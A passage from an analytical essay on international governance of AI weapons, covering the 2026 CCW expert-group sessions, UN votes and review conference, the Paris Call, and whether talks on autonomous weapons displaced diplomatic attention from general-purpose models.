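The majority's decision lets the department stop buying from a company that sets conditions, but does not force the company to remove them. Amodei had written that the department also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force their removal. He thought this was inconsistent because the government was calling Claude both a danger and a necessity. Still, a foreign ministry that hoped companies would restrain military AI while states negotiated had reason to reconsider, at least about American companies.

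Chesterman suggests that the dispute might blur the boundaries between specialists on military AI and those on advanced AI. A disarmament lawyer who wanted to understand the dispute had to learn how developers train and update a model, and an AI safety researcher had to learn what the Pentagon means by "human judgment".

### The last session of the expert group

The GGE met in Geneva from 2 to 6 March, the same week that Hegseth signed the formal designation and Anthropic received it. Liu and Harjani, who attended the session, report in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that governments were still divided on what an autonomous weapon is and what role people should have.

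Governments were starting to agree that the description should include identifying a target, and now argued about how to word it. The states that wanted to keep the word "lethal", however, had gone further and asked that it refer only to effects on people, not on objects. That wording might leave out the coastal drone that dives into radars, because it is aimed at an object.

The complaint about control was that humanitarian law had never defined the terms in the draft. Liu and Harjani attribute the deadlock to geopolitical tension and to the interests of arms exporters, whose governments voiced concerns about innovation and access to technology. They also note that the United States had just used a new one-way attack drone, LUCAS, against Iran. The drone navigates autonomously to a target and explodes on impact. Autonomous navigation alone would not meet the GGE's description, which depends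 on whether the machine or a person selects the target.

The group's final session ran from 31 August to 4 September. In a working paper for the session, ICRC (2026), the Red Cross asked governments to keep the existing elements and add others, including a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It also wanted to limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as a tank or a radar. This would exclude a civilian lorry that becomes a lawful target only because soldiers are using it. A machine is likely to misjudge whether such an object has become a lawful target.

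The group adopted its report by consensus on the last day, and the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had agreed. Delegates had already dropped some of the substance by then, as Austria complained the following week. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report understated the progress governments had made but was good enough to start negotiating from.

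Many governments had reached that view before the session ended. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. By 4 September 2026, the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The organisation, which monitors support for a treaty, counts states that are ready to begin negotiations, whether or not they agree on what the rules should be.

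### 163 votes and a mandate for two more years

On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee urged the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" covering autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

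A year earlier, 164 states had backed a resolution that only asked the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiations". The sponsors asked for more in 2026 and apparently lost almost no support, though the comparison is slightly uneven because the 2025 vote was in the full Assembly and the 2026 vote was in committee.

The public seems to agree with the majority. Løvold cites a survey in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The survey came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, and respondents did not have to weigh what their own army would give up.

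Diplomats were already bargaining over the next mandate. Seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol by the end of 2027. On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol in 2028. Belgium warned that failure would weaken confidence in the CCW's ability to deal with current threats. The treaty's parties had last adopted a protocol in 2003.

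The review conference opened on 16 November and finished on Saturday the 21st, a day late. Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the governments seeking a binding protocol. They argued that states had not written the existing laws of war with automated targeting in mind. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law already covers the technology.

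Because the CCW decides by consensus, the result was closer to the minority's position. The GGE will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and the Stop Killer Robots campaign complained that the compromise would delay a ban on weapons that target people.

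The successive mandates, read together, give Thöni's view some support. In 2021 the parties asked the group for "possible measures", in 2023 for "a set of elements of an instrument", and in 2026 for an instrument. Each mandate committed them to a little more, but none settled whether the result would be binding. Russia and the United States can each still prevent a binding result in 2028.

There was also some disagreement on the same point among the 163 states that voted in favour in October. They had voted for "an instrument", which could be voluntary. Midway through the conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The two figures are not directly comparable because not all UN members belong to the CCW, but support for binding rules is clearly narrower than the October majority.

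Washington's position in Geneva resembled its position towards Anthropic. In both cases, American officials said they would keep people involved in the use of force but refused to let anyone else hold them to it. A binding protocol would limit the state from outside, much as a supplier's contract would, and the administration said in both cases that existing law was enough.

The September report, the October resolution and the November mandate are all about autonomous weapons. The description in the December 2025 draft would cover a general-purpose model only as a component of such a weapon. Even a binding instrument finished on time would not cover the planning work that Claude reportedly did in Iran.

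### Hacking, the Paris Call and a new deadline

A model that can break into computer networks raises a different problem because it needs no weapon. Chesterman considers the lack of red lines for uncontrollable AI the main gap in global governance. In mid-2026, he saw signs that worries about cyberattacks were changing governments' calculations after Anthropic released the model Claude Mythos Preview. His main example is the Trump administration, which arranged for officials to examine frontier models before release.

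This was a notable but limited change for a government that had dismissed "so-called existential risk" at the Security Council the previous September. Companies took part voluntarily and the tests were classified, so other governments had little chance to learn from them. The change came through national security officials worried about hacking, with no apparent link to the work on autonomous weapons.

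On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

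Companies made promises alongside governments in Paris, which they cannot do in a CCW protocol. However, testing and alerts are not specifically military measures, and they would not have resolved the dispute over Claude, which was about permitted uses. Outside testing might have helped with one part of the dispute. Amodei argued that the models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and independent testers could have checked their reliability on particular tasks.

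António Guterres had asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but the Geneva conference ended without one. Two days later, on 23 November, he called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). In his last speech to the Security Council on AI, he had put human control over the use of force first. The new request was much broader, and he gave governments one year to meet it, when the CCW's parties had just given themselves two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons alone.

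## Did the weapons talks displace attention to general-purpose AI?

When Guterres asked for a global framework on AI risks in November 2026, many foreign ministries had been discussing autonomous weapons for twelve years and advanced general-purpose models for about three. The weapons talks may have drawn attention away from general-purpose AI. Nobody can observe what these ministries would have done without the talks, so the best available test is whether other explanations fit the record equally well.

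Several other factors help explain why diplomats paid little attention to general-purpose AI. Hardly anyone in government paid attention to advanced models before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Governments also deliberately kept civilian and military AI apart, and different specialists handled each. Small missions had more AI meetings than they could attend, which is itself a mild form of displacement.

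### Officials outside the weapons talks were late too

Officials outside the weapons talks were also working on AI before 2022. Chesterman dates mainstream discussion of civilian AI governance to around 2016. The UN's telecommunications agency organised the first AI for Good summit in 2017, and UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. That year the European Commission also proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

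The officials behind this work make a useful comparison group because they had little reason to equate AI with killer robots. If the weapons talks kept governments from noticing general-purpose models, officials who were not involved in those talks should have noticed them sooner. But the Commission's proposal did not prepare the EU for ChatGPT, and Chesterman describes "hurried efforts" to fit generative AI into the Act before its adoption in 2024.

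Some researchers had warned publicly about much more capable AI since at least 2015, so foreign ministries could have taken up the subject early. Perhaps one or two would have done so if their AI specialist had not been busy with the weapons talks. But civilian regulators had access to the same warnings and mostly did not act on them either.

Once ChatGPT was widely known, after 2022, governments took up general-purpose AI with little delay. If the weapons talks had been displacing attention to it, the delay should have been longer. SIPRI's yearbook covering 2023 describes that year as the one in which the CCW "lost its monopoly" on the debate about autonomous weapons. Within nine months, governments held the first REAIM summit, the Security Council's first meeting on AI and the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The same governments had earlier needed three years of informal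 meetings to agree to set up an expert group on weapons.

Attention to frontier AI then fell in early 2025, for reasons that had little to do with the Geneva talks. That February, France organised the next large meeting in the Bletchley series, in Paris, and renamed it the AI Action Summit. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin report that the organisers wanted to move beyond a narrow focus on safety towards the benefits of AI. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international safety report commissioned through the series, did not get a place on the official programme to present it. AI companies had no clear opportunity to report on the safety commitments they had made in Seoul the year before. The final declaration, which 62 states signed, was mostly about access, innovation, jobs and sustainability.

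Governments at the Paris summit also adopted a declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons. The summit probably moved away from catastrophic risk because its hosts wanted to focus on investment and access, rather than because weapons displaced general-purpose AI. Critics of the earlier focus on catastrophic risk welcomed the change because it made room for subjects such as energy use and AI's poor performance in languages other than English. The United States, under a new administration that favoured deregulation, didn't sign the main declaration. Britain also declined, citing national security and "global governance".

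### Exemptions that governments wrote on purpose

Most of the important agreements on civilian AI exclude military uses. Drafters who thought AI risk meant weapons would have had little left to write about after excluding them, so the exemptions suggest that governments knew civilian and military AI were separate subjects and wanted to keep them apart.

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* (Csernatoni, 2024) explains that the justification for this exemption was member states' sovereign right to ensure their own security. Because the exemption is limited to exclusive use, if a company sells the same general-purpose model to hospitals and an army, the Act still covers the hospitals' use.

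The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a binding convention on AI with two security exemptions. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though they may choose to, and those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover "matters relating to national defence" at all. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters took the defence clause from the organisation's founding Statute of 1949, so the clause did not come from the weapons talks.

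A third exemption in the same convention, for research and development on systems not yet available for use, probably matters more for frontier AI. It does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could spend months training a powerful model before much of the convention applied to it. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the convention for unclear limits and calls its national security clause a "blanket exemption". The explanatory report is a little more reassuring about systems with both national security and other uses, which stay covered insofar as their intended purpose is unrelated to national security.

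The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States sponsored in March 2024, covered only non-military AI. The UN's *Global Digital Compact*, a set of commitments on digital technology that governments adopted that September, also excluded the military domain. The Compact promised two new bodies, a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and governments spent the first half of 2025 negotiating their mandates.

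The limit became tighter over a few weeks of those negotiations. The second revision of the mandate, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), only recalled that the Compact's own commitments concerned the non-military domain. The third draft, which Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* dates to 24 June, said that the resolution itself "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. By 17 July the fourth draft had extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", which restricted what the Panel's scientists could study.

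Someone evidently wanted military use excluded, but drafts of this kind do not record who asked for a change. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* reports that states clashed over the military use of technology during the Compact negotiations, but does not identify which ones wanted it excluded. Military powers may not have wanted UN scientists looking at their programmes. Supporters of a weapons treaty had a different motive, since a second forum might have given opponents an excuse to stall in the weapons talks. Most delegations may simply have wanted to finish the negotiations.

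| Agreement | What it leaves out | What explains the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | Member states' control over their own security |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | National defence, and national security where a government so chooses | For defence, the organisation's 1949 Statute |
| General Assembly resolution on AI, March 2024 | Military AI | Unclear |
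| General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2024 | Civilian AI | Unclear, but it mirrors the March resolution |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | AI for military purposes | The 2024 Compact, then tighter wording from unnamed delegations |

The weapons talks might have played a part only in the last three. A delegation that wanted military AI kept out of the new panel could say that the Geneva talks were already dealing with it, much as Russia had told the Security Council. Even then, the argument would have kept military uses out of a discussion about civilian AI without excluding general-purpose models.

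The exemptions probably made it easier to regulate those models. In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models should assess four risks by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Officials would have found it much harder to agree on this list if it had also covered what armies may do with the models.

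This limit leaves a gap around any model that has both civilian and military users. Suppose a hospital and an air force use the same language model, and it often states wrong answers with great confidence. The UN panel is allowed to study how this affects patients, but not what happens when the air force uses the model to rank targets, although the fault is the same. Global Partners Digital (2025), a civil society group, warned in June 2025 that the limit risked excluding many systems with both civilian and military uses.

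The talks on military AI did little to make up for the lack of attention to general-purpose AI. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that the June 2026 exchanges in Geneva were mostly about AI in conventional military operations. Participants considered responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges, but did not agree on any.

### Why Bletchley left out the weapons

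The AI Safety Summit of November 2023 was the first large meeting of governments about frontier AI. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* notes that Britain defined the summit's scope precisely, as the safety of foundation models at the research frontier. Foundation models are broad models that people can adapt to many uses. At the summit, 28 governments signed a declaration that targets "highly capable general-purpose AI models", a definition quoted in Whittaker's *Bletchley Declaration signed at UK AI Safety Summit*. The declaration expresses particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and does not mention autonomous weapons.

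Three months earlier, in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023), the British MP Darren Jones had seen little hope of global agreement on military AI, citing the standstill at the UN on autonomous weapons, "blocked at stages by the UK itself". He predicted that the military side would be off the agenda if China came to the summit. China did attend, and it signed the summit's declaration.

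Jones was making a prediction and did not speak for the organisers, so his article doesn't establish why they left weapons out. But he describes a plausible way for the Geneva talks to have influenced work on frontier AI, in which years of deadlock over weapons gave governments a reason to start instead with a subject on which the United States and China might still agree. This account runs against the claim that the weapons talks drew attention away from general-purpose AI.

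At Bletchley, "military" and "national security" meant different things. On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China met to discuss testing new models before and after their release. According to the UK government (2023), ten national governments and the EU agreed with AI companies to collaborate on tests for "critical national security, safety and societal risks". These tests could cover whether a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, but they were not about whether an army should use the model to plan an air strike.

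Some supporters of a weapons treaty were at the summit too. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) notes the number of low- and middle-income countries that attended, among them Nigeria and the Philippines. Both had co-written a draft protocol on autonomous weapons that May. Britain chose whom to invite, so their attendance is better evidence of British diplomacy than of their own priorities. It does show that their work on weapons had not kept them from taking part.

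### Three kinds of AI specialist

In *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), the book that Chesterman reviews, Matthijs Maas divides AI into three areas. "Conventional" AI is ordinary civilian software, such as programs that recommend products or screen job applicants. (The term is unrelated to the "conventional weapons" of the CCW.) "Military" AI covers effects on international security. "Advanced" AI covers the wider dangers of misuse, mistakes and systemic harm that AI safety researchers study.

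Each area has its own specialists. Without the GGE, a disarmament lawyer in a large ministry would probably have spent those ten days a year on cluster munitions or weapons in space, with little apparent reason to start reading about language models.

This explanation understates the role of the weapons talks, which were partly responsible for the separation. Specialists form a community by meeting regularly, and the GGE gave people who worked on military AI a place to meet. Csernatoni complains, much as Liu did, that people often interpret military AI narrowly, as a race to build lethal autonomous weapons. Both describe attention to one military use of AI displacing attention to others, which is a smaller claim than that attention to weapons displaced attention to frontier models.

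Maas wants to bring the three communities together. He doubts that governments can usefully ban AI techniques, because most techniques have both civilian and military uses. He would rather governments focused on capabilities, such as the ability to find weaknesses in software, which matters to a bank, an army and a company deciding whether to release a model. He also thinks expert communities could explain such problems to governments. In *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, Rayón-Viña (2026) objects that Maas does not say who would pay for this work or supervise it. She adds that many public administrations lack the specialised staff his approach requires.

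Chesterman's main objection is that Maas often writes about what "we" should do, using the word more than 400 times by Chesterman's count, when a few companies make the main decisions. This limits how much displacement would have mattered, even if it had happened. A foreign ministry that had studied general-purpose AI from 2018 might have been better prepared in 2023, but it would still have had little say over what OpenAI or Google released.

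The boundaries between military and civilian AI governance have started to weaken, partly because of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In October 2025 the European Commission also included defence among the eleven sectors in its strategy for spreading the use of AI. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin call this a departure from the EU's habit of governing military and civilian AI separately.

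### A crowded spring in New York

There were many meetings in 2025. In a small mission, one person may cover both disarmament and technology, so attending one meeting leaves less time for others.

The calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists three consultations with member states and five readings of the draft mandate between 17 January and 12 May. During the same months, the GGE met for five days in Geneva, members of the Security Council held an informal meeting on AI, and the UN Disarmament Commission discussed emerging technologies. The fifth reading of the panel's mandate and the first day of the General Assembly's two-day consultations on autonomous weapons both took place in New York on 12 May, so anyone responsible for both had to miss at least part of one.

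The final stage was no easier. Chan Valverde, the Costa Rican ambassador who led the negotiations with a Spanish colleague, circulated the final draft on Thursday 17 July (Chan Valverde 2025). Governments had until 1 p.m. on Friday to object, and silence would count as consent. Missions therefore had about a day to read the text, send it to their capitals and get an answer.

This is the easiest form of displacement to observe, but fairly weak support for the claim. The clash on 12 May could have drawn people away from autonomous weapons just as easily as from general-purpose AI. It happened because governments had created so many processes on AI, and removing the GGE would have freed ten days a year but done little to reduce the others. A mission might not have spent those days on frontier models anyway, since it also had to follow trade, climate and several wars.

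The evidence that the GGE slowed other work on weapons is better. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin conclude that its three-year mandate made states cautious in other forums, and that governments put off further steps in New York until they knew how the Geneva talks would end. A similar pause in work on general-purpose AI would be much stronger evidence for the displacement claim, but governments adopted the scientific panel's mandate in August 2025, more than a year before the GGE finished.

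### How five governments divided their effort

If the weapons talks displaced other work, we would expect the governments most involved in them to have done less on general-purpose AI. The five governments below took very different roles.

| Government | Autonomous weapons | Wider military AI | Civilian and frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Preferred a guide to good practice over new law in 2021 | Co-sponsored the 2025 resolution | Hosted Bletchley and founded an AI Safety Institute |
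| Austria | Led the General Assembly's resolutions from 2023 to 2025 | Co-sponsored the 2025 resolution | Not in the Bletchley testing group, but covered by the EU's AI Act |
| Netherlands | Chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026 | Began REAIM and sponsored the resolutions | Not in the Bletchley testing group, but covered by the EU's AI Act |
| South Korea | Not among the 42 states that were ready to negotiate in 2025 | Hosted a REAIM summit and sponsored the resolutions | Hosted the second AI safety summit and joined the Bletchley testing group |
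| Costa Rica | Co-wrote a draft protocol in 2023 | Did not endorse the A Coruña document | Joined the Council of Europe negotiations and co-led those on the UN panel |

Taken alone, the contrast between Britain and Austria fits the displacement claim well, but other factors could also explain it. Austria worked for years on the issue of autonomous weapons and was not prominent on frontier AI, while Britain resisted new law on autonomous weapons and started the AI safety summits. But Britain also has a large AI industry and wanted to lead on AI. Austria belongs to the EU, which regulates general-purpose models for all its members, so Austrian officials concerned about those models had good reason to work through Brussels.

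The Netherlands, by contrast, put its diplomatic effort into military AI as a whole, seemingly because of its long involvement in the weapons talks. This might count as a narrowing of attention, since its best-known AI initiatives all concern armed forces. It might equally have been a sensible choice, since the country could rely on the EU to handle other AI issues.

Costa Rica is the hardest case for the displacement claim to explain. It helped lead the negotiations that created the UN's main bodies on civilian AI, even though it is a small country with a strong commitment to a weapons treaty and should have been among the first to run out of time for other issues. Geography may be part of the explanation, because the GGE meets in Geneva and the panel negotiations took place in New York, where Costa Rica has a separate mission. The panel also covers much more than frontier models, so helping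 to lead those talks does not prove expertise in those models.

Larger groups suggest much the same. Of the ten national governments in the Bletchley testing group, three (France, Germany and Italy) later joined the 42 that were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons. That is 30 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent of all CCW parties. Of the eleven non-European states (counting the Holy See) that joined the Council of Europe's negotiations as observers, four had co-written the 2023 draft protocol on weapons: Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay. Both groups are tiny, and many of the governments that wrote the protocol are Latin American. Neither comparison could detect a small effect. But if work on weapons had seriously reduced work on other AI, fewer governments should have taken part in both.

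### The case that the talks were good practice

Some people think the talks helped. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* (2020), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued that governing autonomous weapons would be practice for governing artificial general intelligence. He was writing for readers who worried about human extinction and considered these weapons a minor issue.

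He starts with similarities between the two problems. Rival states may race to build either technology and neglect safety for fear of falling behind, and secrecy makes agreement harder in both cases. Both technologies are dangerous at first because they work badly, and become dangerous later because they work well. The technical difficulty is also similar. A weapon that fights other autonomous weapons should be predictable to its owner but unpredictable to the enemy, and designers may have to give up some of the owner's ability to predict it to make it harder for the enemy to predict.

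Aguirre also wrote that civilian bodies such as the OECD leave out military matters to make agreement easier, but then get no practice with questions of national power, which would dominate a race to build general intelligence. He thought autonomous weapons were the easiest place to start, because most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them and few interest groups were lobbying for them.

Six years later governments still had no treaty. If this was the easy case, that is discouraging for the hard one. Aguirre could reply that a failed rehearsal is still useful if the participants learn why it failed. Some of them may have concluded, as Jones did, that they should leave armies out.

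The talks did at least train people. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian diplomat who chaired the GGE in 2018, later became the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology. At the Paris summit in 2025, he argued that the private sector should not be the only source of money for AI research, a subject well outside the GGE's mandate. One career is weak evidence, and Gill might have reached the same post without chairing the GGE. But his example shows that someone could work on autonomous weapons for years and still see AI as more than a weapons problem.

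It is less clear how far such experience transfers to frontier models. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that arms control is not ready for the problems these models will bring to war. They cite a Cold War treaty on nuclear missiles, under which inspectors used a device that measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for detecting whether an AI model will behave dangerously. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to work on this with arms-control experts, which suggests that the two professions were still not working closely together after twelve years of meetings in Geneva.

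The GGE's technology-neutral approach may have been part of the problem. It worked reasonably well for a weapon with a narrow task, but it prepares diplomats poorly to judge a general-purpose model, because much of the danger depends on what the model can do and how well anyone can test it.

Another argument for the talks is their possible effect on public opinion. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, suggest that fear of machines that attack without human control could build support for wider oversight of AI, much as fear of nuclear war helped build support for arms control. The campaign against killer robots is some evidence for this, since it got autonomous weapons onto the CCW's agenda within a year. But fear did not lead to a treaty, and people who fear armed drones will not necessarily worry about a chatbot that can help someone design a virus.

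### What it would take to ask the diplomats

Interviews with diplomats could settle some of this. *Strained missions* and the study by Blanchard and Goussac, both mentioned earlier, included such interviews, but neither was designed to test whether attention to weapons had delayed attention to general-purpose models.

A study of whether the weapons talks displaced attention to general-purpose AI would need evidence beyond opinions. A diplomat who spent 2018 on autonomous weapons may remember that nobody discussed language models, while a colleague in the digital ministry was already reading about them. Researchers could ask each ministry when it first made an official responsible for general-purpose AI, whether that person also covered the GGE, and what other work the person gave up. Old staff lists and job descriptions would be more reliable than memories, which the release of ChatGPT has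 probably influenced.
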